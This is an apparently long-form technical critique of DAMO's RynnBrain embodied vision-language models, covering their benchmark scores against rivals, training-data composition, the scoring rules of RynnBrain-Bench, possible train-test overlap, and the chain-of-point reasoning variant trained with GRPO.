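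Part of RynnBrain's gain on MMSI may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-VL-30B scores 21.1%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. A score below chance often means that the scoring program could not read some of the answers. DAMO's listed prompt for MMSI contains only the question, with no instructions on answer format, and RynnBrain's training data included many multiple-choice questions. The 18-point improvement at this size therefore probably overstates the gain in spatial understanding.

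RynnBrain is worse at reading text than Qwen3-VL, the model it is built on. On EgoTextVQA, RynnBrain-8B scores 31.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B scores 38.9, and the gap between the 30B models is also about seven points. The drop is surprising because DAMO's training data included about a million samples on reading text in first-person videos. Dang and colleagues do not explain it. One possible reason is that the EgoTextVQA prompt asks for as much detail as possible, and a model trained on short answers may leave out details the scorer looks for. Qwen3-VL may be the better choice for a robot that has to read labels, for example to pick the right medicine bottle.

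QAEgo4D is the public benchmark that most directly tests the "memory" Alibaba advertised, because its questions are about things seen earlier in a video. Embodied pretraining made no measurable difference to the scores. RynnBrain-8B scores 43.9 and its base model 44.0, while the 30B version and its base model both score 47.3. RynnBrain adds the ability to mark a position in an earlier frame, but QAEgo4D doesn't measure this because its answers are in words.

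The eight general tests measure how much of Qwen3-VL's broader ability RynnBrain retains. They cover diagrams (AI2D), charts (ChartQA), documents (DocVQA), infographics (InfoVQA), photographs (RealWorldQA) and videos (MVBench, EgoSchema and VideoMME).

| Test | RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | RynnBrain-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 86.3 | 85.7 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| ChartQA | 86.5 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 83.7 |
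| DocVQA | 96.2 | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.0 |
| InfoVQA | 83.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 82.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 67.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 73.7 |
| MVBench | 69.5 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| EgoSchema | 69.7 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| VideoMME | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 74.5 |

On average, RynnBrain-8B scores 0.8 points below its base model and RynnBrain-30B 0.4 points below. This supports Dang and colleagues' statement that the models kept their general abilities. But both sizes lose about four points on RealWorldQA, and the 30B model is worse on all three video tests, including EgoSchema, which uses first-person videos. The 30B model's gain on ChartQA is doubtful. In DAMO's own run, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 83.7, six points below the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which suggests a problem with the run.

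### Why the grasp scores are so low

RynnBrain has the best grasp scores in both tables, but they are low. The 8B model scores 26.6 on Cornell-Grasp and 14.1 on VMRD-Grasp, after training on about a million grasp samples. Dang and colleagues describe these results as "significantly exceeding other 8B-scale models", but Cosmos-Reason2 is only 0.4 points behind on VMRD-Grasp. RynnBrain-2B scores 20.9 on Cornell-Grasp, below Qwen3-VL-8B's 21.2.

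The scores do not measure the share of objects a robot would drop. DAMO's own team criticised this kind of test in *RynnBrain 1.1*. The test usually compares the model's rectangle with a reference rectangle by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Most objects can be held in several ways. If the reference marks the handle of a mug and the model marks the rim on the other side, the rectangles do not overlap and the answer scores zero, even though the grasp might work. The size of the rectangle also depends on the gripper and on the habits of the people who labelled the pictures. For the newer models, the team replaced the rectangle with a contact point and an angle.

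Some rivals may have scored low because of the output format. Pelican-VL scores zero on both grasp tests, at 7B and at 72B, and RoboBrain 2.0 never exceeds 0.7. The prompt asks for the four corners of a rectangle between DAMO's own grasp tags, a format RynnBrain was trained on. Models that found the object but wrote the rectangle in another format could have lost every point, depending on how strict the scoring program was.

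### Settings that changed from test to test

Dang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to 0.2 on the tests where RynnBrain drew its tokens at random, including ERQA, RoboSpatial and ShareRobot. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it picks the first about 88% of the time. The other settings limit the draw to the 50 most probable tokens at most, and to only as many of those as are needed to reach a combined probability of 95%.

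Sampling at this temperature changes few answers. The concern is that DAMO chose the setting after seeing its effect on the tests. Trying two settings and keeping the better one tends to raise the score slightly, even if the settings are equally good. DAMO does not report the scores without sampling, so the size of the benefit is unknown. On ERQA, a gain of three questions would account for RynnBrain-8B's lead over Cosmos-Reason2.

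Enlarging small pictures for RefSpatial and ShareRobot may also have raised scores. A photograph of 640 by 480 pixels normally becomes 300 visual tokens for the language model, and more than 1,000 after enlargement. Enlargement adds no detail, but each token represents a smaller part of the picture, which can make pointing more precise.

Dang and colleagues do not say whether the other models received the same treatment. Their tables use an asterisk to mark scores that DAMO reproduced itself. Cosmos-Reason2's 33.1 on RefSpatial-Bench is marked, so DAMO could have enlarged the images for that model too. The 53.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B, RynnBrain-8B's base model, is unmarked and presumably comes from another source with other settings. RynnBrain-8B's 5.8-point gain over its base model on this test may therefore be partly due to the larger images. Because both models are open, this could easily be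 checked by running them on the same enlarged images, once with sampling on and once with it off.

Scores for the same model can also differ between runs. DAMO's score for Gemini 3 Pro on RoboSpatial was 56.0 in February and 53.0 in *RynnBrain 1.1*. A change of this size would not erase RynnBrain-8B's 17-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on that test, but it could erase leads of less than a point on other tests.

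### What "state of the art" amounts to

"State of the art" normally means the best published result, but DAMO's tables leave out at least one strong competitor, SenseNova-SI, a family of models trained for spatial questions. DAMO knew of the project, because it trained RynnBrain on 800,000 samples from the SenseNova team and cites the 2025 preprint. The version published in 2026, *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, reports scores of 68.8 on VSI-Bench, 43.3 on MMSI and 85.7 on MindCube. RynnBrain scores higher on VSI-Bench but lower on the other two, by 22 points on MindCube. SenseNova-SI is a narrower model, though, and a newer version scored only 8.6 when DAMO later tested it on RefSpatial-Bench.

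With SenseNova-SI and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 included, the best RynnBrain score on each test compares with the best rival as follows:

| Test | Best RynnBrain | Best other model | Result for RynnBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoTaskQA | 78.9 | 68.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Clear lead |
| Open-X VQA | 83.4 | 76.8 (Qwen3-VL-30B) | Clear lead |
| VSI-Bench | 74.5 | 68.8 (SenseNova-SI) | Clear lead |
| VMRD-Grasp | 14.5 | 13.7 (Cosmos-Reason2-8B) | Ahead by less than a point |
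| RoboSpatial | 73.1 | 72.4 (RoboBrain 2.0-32B) | Ahead by less than a point |
| Cornell-Grasp | 33.6 | 33.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Ahead by less than a point |
| QAEgo4D | 47.3 | 47.3 (Qwen3-VL-30B) | Tie |
| ShareRobot, affordance | 44.7 | 47.2 (Qwen3-VL-30B) | Behind |
| ShareRobot, trajectory (lower is better) | 0.31 | 0.24 (RoboBrain 2.0-32B) | Behind |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 59.2 | 65.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Behind |
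| MMSI | 39.6 | 49.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Behind |
| EgoTextVQA (indoor) | 34.6 | 49.6 (GPT-5.2) | Far behind |
| MindCube | 63.4 | 85.7 (SenseNova-SI) | Far behind |
| ERQA | 46.8 | 70.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Far behind |

RynnBrain had a clear lead on three public tests in February 2026. By July, Molmo2-ER, an open model with 5 billion parameters, had matched its score of 74.5 on one of them, VSI-Bench. Among the models of about 8 billion parameters that DAMO tested, a RynnBrain model led on 11 of the 14 tests and tied with MiMo-Embodied-7B on ERQA. Another model was better only at reading text and recalling earlier events.

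## The training data, DAMO's own benchmark and how far they overlap

DAMO used 19.89 million samples for embodied pretraining, and it made some of them by labelling its own household videos. It built its benchmark, RynnBrain-Bench, from the same kind of video with similar labelling methods. RynnBrain's lead on this benchmark is much larger than on most public tests, and part of that lead probably comes from training on DAMO's notation and style of question.

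### What the 19.89 million samples contain

| Group | Type of sample | Millions |
|---|---|---|
| General | Ordinary questions about images and videos | 4.80 |
| Understanding | Tasks in first-person and robot videos | 2.77 |
| Understanding | Distances, directions and layout | 2.50 |
| Understanding | Properties of objects | 1.10 |
| Understanding | Reading text | 1.00 |
| Understanding | Counting | 0.30 |
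| Location | Areas | 3.37 |
| Location | Objects | 1.20 |
| Location | Affordance points | 1.13 |
| Location | Grasps | 1.00 |
| Location | Trajectories | 0.56 |
| Planning | Next step of a task, with positions | 0.16 |

About a quarter of the samples are general material, which DAMO included to preserve the model's broader abilities. Planning samples make up less than 1% and come from DAMO's own data and two public collections of robot recordings, AgibotWorld and Open X-Embodiment. An in-house model split long tasks into steps, people checked the steps, and DAMO added boxes and points to randomly chosen frames.

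By Dang and colleagues' counts for each type of sample, DAMO labelled about 4.6 million samples itself and took the rest from existing collections. Some of the counts in their text disagree with their table. The text's counts for areas add up to 2.9 million samples, but the table lists 3.37 million. Those for affordance points add up to 0.74 million, against 1.13 million in the table. For grasps, the text gives 1.3 million and the table 1.00 million.

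For DAMO's training samples on reading text, annotators went through 85,324 short clips from three public collections of first-person video. They transcribed the text, outlined it, and picked the frames where it first appeared and where it was clearest. GPT-5.2 then wrote 256,000 questions about practical situations, and templates produced another 722,000 standard questions, such as what a label says or when it appears. The template questions made up about three quarters of the total, which may be one reason the training did not help on EgoTextVQA.

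### Spatial questions computed from video

To write questions such as how far a chair is from a table, DAMO needed to know the distances between objects in thousands of videos filmed with an ordinary camera. Dang and colleagues outline the method, but most of the details are in their paper on the earlier RynnEC model. For RynnEC, the team filmed about 100 videos in each house, varying the light and the height of the camera and including turns and close-ups to imitate a robot's view.

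The software first finds the objects in each video. Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier Alibaba model, lists the kinds of objects that appear. A detector called Grounding DINO 1.5 searches for them in one frame per second, and SAM 2, a model that outlines and tracks objects, follows each one through the frames in between. If a new outline and a tracked one overlap by more than half, the software treats them as the same object. It also tracks each new object back four seconds, in case the detector missed it earlier.

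Next, a program called MASt3R-SLAM reconstructs the room as a cloud of 3D points. It compares frames to estimate where the camera was at each moment and where the visible surfaces are. The outlines from the previous step determine which points belong to the chair and which to the table.

The cloud may be tilted, because the program has no reference for which way is up. To find the floor, the software uses RANSAC, which fits planes to small random sets of points and keeps the plane that passes close to the most points. It does this ten times, each time leaving out the points of the planes it has already found. The camera was roughly level at the start of the video, so the software picks the plane closest to horizontal in the camera's starting orientation and rotates the whole cloud until that plane is level.

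After that, the answers are a matter of geometry. Suppose the nearest points of two objects, in metres, are (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) and (1.6, 2.8, 0.5):

distance = √(0.6² + 0.8² + 0²) = 1.0

A template supplies the wording, and the software fills in the objects and the answer. In one of DAMO's examples, boxes mark one object in frame 0 and the other in frame 2, and the answer is 1.02 metres. Other templates are for questions about how far the robot must turn to face an object. If the camera's compass heading is 30 degrees in the last frame and the object lies at 40 degrees, the answer is 10 degrees clockwise.

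DAMO produced 855,000 questions about videos and 272,000 about single images with this method. The method's weakness is that errors in the reconstruction become errors in the answers. If the program makes a room 10% too large, every distance in it is also 10% too large. A person checking the question against the video can hardly tell whether a gap is 1.0 or 1.1 metres.

### Instructions from a language model, points from people

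For affordance points and trajectories in video, a language model writes an instruction for a clip from a house tour and a person marks the answer, because details such as where to press to switch off a lamp can't be calculated from geometry. DAMO's example instructions include turning off the lights in a room, pressing the C key on a white keyboard and wiping a radiator with a small blue cloth.

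For an affordance point, the annotator chooses the key frame and marks the spot. For a trajectory, the annotator chooses the frame where the movement starts and marks points along the path, for example from a kettle to the hotplate on its left. The kettle isn't actually moved, so the label records where a person thought it should go. Because the points are marked on a flat image, the same line could represent a path over a cup or through it.

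DAMO labelled 18,000 video clips in this way, 6,000 each for affordance points, trajectories and areas. These samples make up less than a thousandth of the training data. DAMO made far more samples from single images of indoor scenes: 476,000 for affordance points, 507,000 for trajectories and 448,000 for areas. The model can learn where to point from these images, but not how to pick the right frame from a video. Another 222,000 video samples for areas came from a public collection.

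### RynnBrain-Bench

RynnBrain-Bench has 12,000 questions about 3,616 clips of household video, with 577,998 frames. Dang and colleagues built it because existing tests mostly referred to objects in words alone or required pointing in a single picture. RynnBrain-Bench questions can refer to an object by its frame number and coordinates, and the location tasks require the model to find both the right moment in the video and the right place.

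The benchmark covers 21 abilities in four groups: object cognition, spatial cognition, grounding and pointing. DAMO reports six scores because it divides pointing into areas, affordance points and trajectories.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Object | Describe a marked object or count objects | Grade from GPT-4o |
| RynnBrain-Spatial | Estimate sizes, distances and directions | Formula for numbers, GPT-4o for words |
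| RynnBrain-Grounding | Find an object and draw a box around it | Right or wrong |
| RynnBrain-Area | Mark points in a region | Share of points inside the region |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | Mark where to act on an object | Falls with distance from the reference |
| RynnBrain-Trajectory | Mark a path for a movement | Falls with distance between the paths |

OpenAI's GPT-4o grades answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Some questions are marked only right or wrong, while others allow partial credit in steps of 0.2. Numerical answers about sizes and distances earn partial credit for near misses, as they do on VSI-Bench. In the four location tests, the model being tested scores zero if it picks a frame for which the reference has no answer.

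### How the location scores work

In RynnBrain-Grounding, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box, measured as in the grasp tests, is more than 0.5. For example, the reference box around a cup might run from 200 to 400 in both directions, and the model's box might be the same size but 50 units too far right. The boxes share 150 × 200 = 30,000 square units and together cover 50,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the answer is correct. With a shift of 100 units, the overlap drops to 20,000 ÷ 60,000 = 0.33, and the answer scores zero.

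The area score is the percentage of the model's points that fall inside the reference region. If the region is a free part of a table and four of the model's five points land in it, the score is 80. A single point in the middle scores 100, so showing how far the free space extends doesn't raise the score.

For trajectories, DAMO uses the discrete Fréchet distance. A common way to explain it is to imagine a person stepping along the points of one path while a dog steps along the other. Either can wait, but neither can go back, and the distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. Take two paths in a picture one unit wide and one unit high:

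Reference: (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7), (0.8, 0.5)

Model: (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.5)

The paths start and end at the same points. Their middle points are 0.2 apart, and the model's other two points are further than that from the middle of the reference path, so the Fréchet distance is 0.2. If the model listed its points in reverse order, the paths would start 0.6 apart and the Fréchet distance would be 0.6. DAMO's software first replaces each path with 15 evenly spaced points, which doesn't change the result in this example.

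The software then converts the distance D into a score, exp(−λD). Dang and colleagues do not give the value of the constant λ. If λ is 1, the model's path scores 82 and the reversed path scores 55, even though the reversed path would move the object in the wrong direction.

The affordance score has the same form without the constant:

score = 100 × exp(−d)

Here d is the distance from the model's point to the nearest reference point, again in a picture one unit wide and high. The score falls slowly:

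| Distance | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 95 |
| 0.10 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 82 |
| 0.50 | 61 |
| 1.41 (opposite corners) | 24 |

A point that misses by a fifth of the picture's width still scores 82. A model that always found a valid frame and pointed at its centre would never score below 49, and it would average about 69 if the targets were spread evenly across the picture.

This makes the differences between models look smaller. RynnBrain-8B scores 90.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B 82.9. If both always picked a valid frame, their typical misses would be about 0.10 and 0.19, so a 7.5-point lead would mean that RynnBrain's points are almost twice as close to the target. If some of the lost points come from invalid frames, the misses in the other frames are smaller than these estimates. A model scoring 90 can still miss small objects, because a sideways miss of 0.10 in a frame 640 pixels wide is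 64 pixels, enough to miss a drawer handle 40 pixels wide.

### The six scores

| Test | RynnBrain-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | RynnBrain-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.2 | 41.8 | 37.2 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 53.1 |
| Spatial | 59.9 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 59.3 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| Grounding | 81.6 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 83.9 | 76.4 | 59.2 | 11.2 |
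| Area | 56.2 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 59.4 | 30.9 | 61.5 | 35.8 |
| Affordance | 90.4 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 86.0 | 83.3 |
| Trajectory | 64.5 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 70.5 |

A RynnBrain model has the best score on four of the six tests. Gemini 3 Pro leads on areas and trajectories, and GPT-5.2 also beats both RynnBrain models on trajectories.

RynnBrain-8B scores an average of 18 points higher than Qwen3-VL-8B on DAMO's six tests. Its average lead on the public embodied tests is eight points, excluding ShareRobot trajectories, which use a different scale. On DAMO's tests, the lead ranges from 29 points on questions about objects to one point on trajectories, although DAMO trained the model on more than half a million trajectories.

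### Rooms, labels and notation that RynnBrain already knew

The benchmark clips come from the same kind of home video as the training data. Dang and colleagues built RynnEC's benchmark from ten houses that were not in its training set, but they mention no such separation in the RynnBrain report. The team filmed many videos in each house, so if DAMO set aside individual videos instead of whole houses, most of the test rooms could also be in the training data. RynnBrain could then have learned, for example, how wide a particular sofa is.

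Even with separate houses, the shared labelling method would help RynnBrain. If the 3D reconstruction tends to make rooms too large, distances in both the training and benchmark answers will be too large, and a model trained on those answers will learn to overestimate in the same way. A rival that estimates the true distance will lose points. The wording of answers could have a similar effect. Qwen2.5-VL wrote many of the training answers about objects, and DAMO also started the benchmark from AI-generated questions and answers. If GPT-4o compares each answer with a reference, it may give higher scores to a model that has learned to use similar phrasing.

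Notation probably matters most on the object test, where questions identify an object by a frame number and the corners of a box. RynnBrain was trained on this notation throughout, while a rival model has to work out which frame is meant and what the box encloses before answering. This would help explain why even RynnBrain-2B scores 70.7 on the object test, compared with 53.1 for GPT-5.2. On RealWorldQA, a public test with ordinary questions about photographs, GPT-5.2 scores 82.5 and RynnBrain-2B scores 60.4. An outsider could measure the effect of the notation by drawing the box onto the frame and asking the same question in plain words.

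The grounding test shows signs of a similar problem with output. RoboBrain 2.0-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both score zero there. Yet RoboBrain scores 76.1 on affordance points, so it must have picked a valid frame in at least 76% of those questions. A model that can do that should get some boxes right, so it more likely wrote its boxes in a form the scoring program could not use, such as pixel coordinates. DAMO's prompt specifies the required format, so the models are partly at fault, but a score of zero is weak evidence about whether they could find the object.

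### Practice for the public tests

Several public tests are also closely related to RynnBrain's training data. DAMO trained the model on EgoTaskQA, QAEgo4D and ShareRobot, collections that share their names with tests. It also used RefSpatial, which comes from the same project as RefSpatial-Bench, and Robo2VLM, the source of Open-X VQA. Some of the researchers who created VSI-Bench also worked on VSI-590K, another collection in the training data.

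If these collections explained RynnBrain's results, its gains over Qwen3-VL should be larger on the related tests than on the others. They are not consistently larger:

| Test | Related training collection | Gain, 8B | Gain, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoTaskQA | EgoTaskQA | +14.7 | +14.7 |
| Open-X VQA | Robo2VLM | +14.2 | +6.6 |
| VSI-Bench | VSI-590K | +10.7 | +8.7 |
| ShareRobot, affordance | ShareRobot | +7.7 | −4.0 |
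| RefSpatial-Bench | RefSpatial | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| QAEgo4D | QAEgo4D | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Average of these six** | | **+8.8** | **+5.4** |
| MindCube | None by name | +20.6 | +24.4 |
| RoboSpatial | None by name | +14.9 | +14.6 |
| MMSI | None by name | +10.0 | +18.4 |
| VMRD-Grasp | None by name | +7.0 | +6.5 |
| Cornell-Grasp | None by name | +5.4 | +3.7 |
| ERQA | None by name | +2.0 | +3.3 |
| EgoTextVQA | None by name | −7.3 | −6.7 |
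| **Average of these seven** | | **+7.5** | **+9.2** |

For the 8B model, the average gain on tests with a related collection is only about one point higher than on the rest. For the 30B model, the average gain is higher on the rest, though Qwen3-VL-30B's unusually low MMSI score exaggerates the gain on that test. These averages are rough because a point does not mean the same thing on every test.

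Training data can raise a test score in two ways. The test questions and their answers may leak into the training data. A high score could then come from memory and would be little help in predicting how the model will do in a new room. The training data may also include the same type of question about different scenes. Estimating thousands of distances in other living rooms teaches a model something useful, but its score will overstate how well it handles unfamiliar types of questions.

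Dang and colleagues do not specify which parts of EgoTaskQA, QAEgo4D and the other collections they used for training. Researchers normally keep the training and test parts of such collections separate, and the scores contain no clear sign that test questions leaked into the training data. The best evidence against a leak is that RynnBrain did no better than Qwen3-VL on QAEgo4D, where it should have scored higher if it had memorised the test questions.

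RynnBrain's results fit practice on similar tasks better than training on related collections. The model gained almost 15 points on RoboSpatial without a related collection in its training data, but part of that test consists of marking free space, and DAMO trained the model on 3.37 million samples of marking areas. The small gain on ERQA also fits, because its questions are so varied that practice on particular tasks would help less.

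The largest gain, on MindCube, may also come from training on similar questions among the 800,000 samples from SenseNova-SI. *RynnBrain 1.1* reports that a SenseNova model with 8 billion parameters scores 92.1 on MindCube but only 40.0 on ERQA, which suggests that SenseNova's training included many questions like those in MindCube. DAMO does not list the question types in the samples it used, so it is unclear how many such questions RynnBrain was trained on.

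### Gemini 3 Pro's changed scores

Between February and July, Gemini 3 Pro's scores changed on three of DAMO's six tests:

| Test | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 44.6 | 58.4 |
| Spatial | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Grounding | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| Area | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| Affordance | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Trajectory | 72.0 | 72.0 |

In the new figures, RynnBrain-30B's lead falls from 29 points to 15 on the object test and from 30 to 21 on the spatial test. *RynnBrain 1.1* gives no reason for the change. The model page, Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1 9B*, only refers readers to the RynnScale software for evaluation details.

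A change of settings is one plausible explanation. In February, Dang and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro with its "thinking" mode on, to compare it with RynnBrain-CoP. It scored 50.7 on areas and 60.6 on trajectories, each about 11 points below its score in the main table. Settings can therefore shift Gemini's scores by almost as much as the rise on the object test. A different grader could explain part of the rise on the object and spatial tests, where GPT-4o does some or all of the grading, but not the rise on grounding, which is scored by a formula.

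DAMO left the object and spatial scores of older rival models unchanged, including Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Pelican-VL-72B. If it improved the prompt or the scoring for Gemini, the same change may raise their scores too. The July table also lists NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2-32B with the same four location scores as the 8B version (60.0, 37.6, 83.9 and 64.0). Two models of different sizes are very unlikely to match to the decimal on four tests, so DAMO probably copied the smaller model's results into the larger one's column.

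## RynnBrain-CoP: reasoning that marks positions in the video

Unlike the general RynnBrain models, which answer directly, RynnBrain-CoP-8B writes out its reasoning first. When it names something in the scene, it adds a frame number and a box or a few points. Dang and colleagues call this chain-of-point reasoning. They made the model by training RynnBrain-8B further on questions whose answer is an area, an affordance point or a trajectory. It scores about seven points higher than RynnBrain-8B on trajectories, three higher on areas and the same on affordance points. Dang and colleagues also claim that marking positions makes a model less likely to invent objects or details, but they did not test this.

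### A pillow and a pair of chopsticks

In one of DAMO's two printed examples, the robot has to lift the patterned pillow on the far left of a sofa. The model reasons as follows, with all marks in frame 7 of the video:

| Step | Mark |
|---|---|
| Find the sofa, the large piece of furniture in the centre | Points (940, 939), (559, 612), (806, 808), (530, 681) |
| Search the sofa for a patterned pillow | The same four points |
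| Note two patterned pillows with cartoon faces on the sofa | Box from (213, 185) to (480, 489), and the sofa's points again |
| Choose the pillow on the far left | The same box |
| Decide to grasp a soft object by its main body | None |
| Place the affordance point on the pillow's surface | The same box |
| **Answer** | Point (347, 369) |

The answer agrees with the box, as the point is almost exactly centered horizontally and 32 units below the box's center. All four sofa points lie to the right of the pillow, so they don't narrow down the search. The output mentions two pillows but includes only one box, so a reader can't use the marks to check which pillow is further left.

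In the other example, the robot has to move black chopsticks from a container on the left to a metal rack on the right. The model draws a box around the chopsticks in frame 2, from (81, 352) to (206, 470), and marks the container with three points in the same frame. It marks the rack in frame 5. According to its reasoning, the path starts at the chopsticks, goes up and to the right, and ends on the rack. It then gives this path in frame 2:

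(258, 404), (306, 354), (413, 406), (501, 465)

The path starts 52 units to the right of the box, about 5% of the picture's width. Either the box or the starting point is wrong, and a gripper that closed at the start of the path could miss the chopsticks. The marks don't show whether the path ends at the rack, because the rack's points belong to a different frame and the camera may have moved between the two. The model generates the answer after the marks and can use them, but the answer can still contradict them.

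### Supervised examples

DAMO built the examples for the first training stage from its existing questions about areas, affordance points and trajectories. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from Alibaba, drafted the reasoning from the instruction and the video frames. It put square brackets around each thing that might need a mark, such as "[white flower-patterned wallpaper]". An in-house model then sorted the bracketed items into objects and areas.

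Human annotators checked the reasoning and the sorting. For each object or area, they chose the clearest frame, then drew a box around the object or placed points on the area. DAMO inserted the coordinates after the bracketed names and trained RynnBrain-8B for one pass over the resulting data. Dang and colleagues do not say how many examples they used.

The sentences in these examples do not depend on the coordinates, because the large model wrote its draft before anyone had placed the marks. No example would include reasoning such as "this pillow is further left because its box starts at 213 and the other's starts at 600." A model trained on them learns to attach a position to a name but gets little practice using that position in the next step.

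### Learning from five answers at a time

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and the training software makes the better ones more likely. DAMO used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model answers each question five times, and a formula gives each answer a reward. The software then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is than the rest of the group:

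Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the mean and standard deviation cover the five rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Their mean is 0.6, and their standard deviation is:

√((0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04) ÷ 4) = 0.2

| Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
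| 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Some software divides by 5 instead of 4 under the square root, which makes the advantages about 12% larger. Either way, training makes the first two answers more likely and the other three less likely. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory.

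The advantage applies to the whole output, including the reasoning, so if the answer with a reward of 0.9 contains a false sentence or a misplaced box, training makes that error more likely too.

Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. For each answer, training tries to increase this quantity:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A) − 0.02 × D

The ratio ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.28. Once a good answer has become 28% more likely, or a bad one 20% less likely, the first term stops moving its probability further in that direction. D measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, normally the model at the start of this stage.

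DAMO used 30,000 questions and went through them ten times, generating 1.5 million answers in total. To choose the questions, it had a supervised model answer a set of candidates and kept those with scores between 40 and 80 out of 100. It did this to remove questions that were too easy to need reasoning or too ambiguous. It also added some questions for which the model had chosen the wrong frame.

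The filter also suits GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. If all five answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. If the rewards are nearly tied, trivial differences count too much, because the formula divides by the rewards' spread. For example, rewards of 0.909, 0.907, 0.905, 0.905 and 0.904 produce practically the same advantages as those in the table. Very easy questions would often produce such near-ties.

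### The three rewards

The rewards use coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

trajectory: r = exp(−λ₁F)

affordance: r = exp(−λ₂B)

area: r = points inside the correct region ÷ all points given

F is the Fréchet distance between the model's path and the reference path, as in DAMO's benchmark. λ₁ and λ₂ are constants whose values are not stated.

For affordance points, B is the average of two distances. The first is the mean distance from each of the model's points to the nearest reference point, and the second is the mean distance from each reference point to the nearest of the model's points. Suppose a cupboard has handles at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5), and the model marks only the handle at (0.2, 0.5), with no error. The first distance is 0 and the second is (0 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.3, so B is 0.15, and with λ₂ = 1 the reward is 0.86. The benchmark uses only the first distance, so this answer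 would get full marks there.

The trajectory and area rewards are otherwise the same as the benchmark's scoring rules, so the model was trained on the same measures that DAMO then used to compare it with its rivals. On areas, the model can earn a higher reward by writing fewer points and keeping them near the middle. Some of its three-point gain in score may come from these more cautious answers.

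All three formulas reward only the final position, so a model that draws its boxes around the wrong sofa but finds the right pillow gets the full reward. *iVGR* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the marks, with a separate reward for the overlap between the boxes in a model's reasoning and reference boxes. DAMO could have done something similar for the questions in its supervised examples, since its annotators had drawn boxes for them.

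### Scores with and without the extra training

Dang and colleagues compared RynnBrain-CoP-8B with eight other models on the affordance, area and trajectory tests from RynnBrain-Bench, running every model in "thinking" mode. RynnBrain-CoP-8B had the highest average score, 73.8, followed by MiMo-Embodied-7B (65.8), Gemini 3 Pro (65.1) and GPT-5.2 (63.2).

The main tables in the same report cover the same three tests, and several of the scores there are quite different:

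| Model | Comparison | Affordance | Area | Trajectory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-8B | Main | 90.4 | 56.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| RynnBrain-CoP-8B | Thinking | 90.3 | 59.6 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Main | 86.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Thinking | 83.9 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Both | 83.3 | 35.8 | 70.5 | 63.2 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | Main | 84.4 | 49.4 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
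| MiMo-Embodied-7B | Thinking | 85.3 | 47.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Main | 86.2 | 30.9 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Thinking | 62.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Main | 82.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Thinking | 56.7 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 41.3 |

Most of RynnBrain-CoP's lead predates its chain-of-point training. RynnBrain-8B averages 70.4, which already beats every rival in the thinking comparison. The training added just over three points to that average, nearly all from trajectories and areas. The general 8B and 30B models also pass 90 on affordance points, with scores of 90.4 and 90.5, although Dang and colleagues call RynnBrain-CoP the only model to do so.

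RynnBrain-CoP's lead over Gemini 3 Pro depends on which Gemini scores are used. Gemini averages almost nine points lower with thinking mode on, but less than one point lower with its scores from the main table, where it beats RynnBrain-CoP on both areas and trajectories. The fairest comparison would use each model's better setting, which puts the two models about equal.

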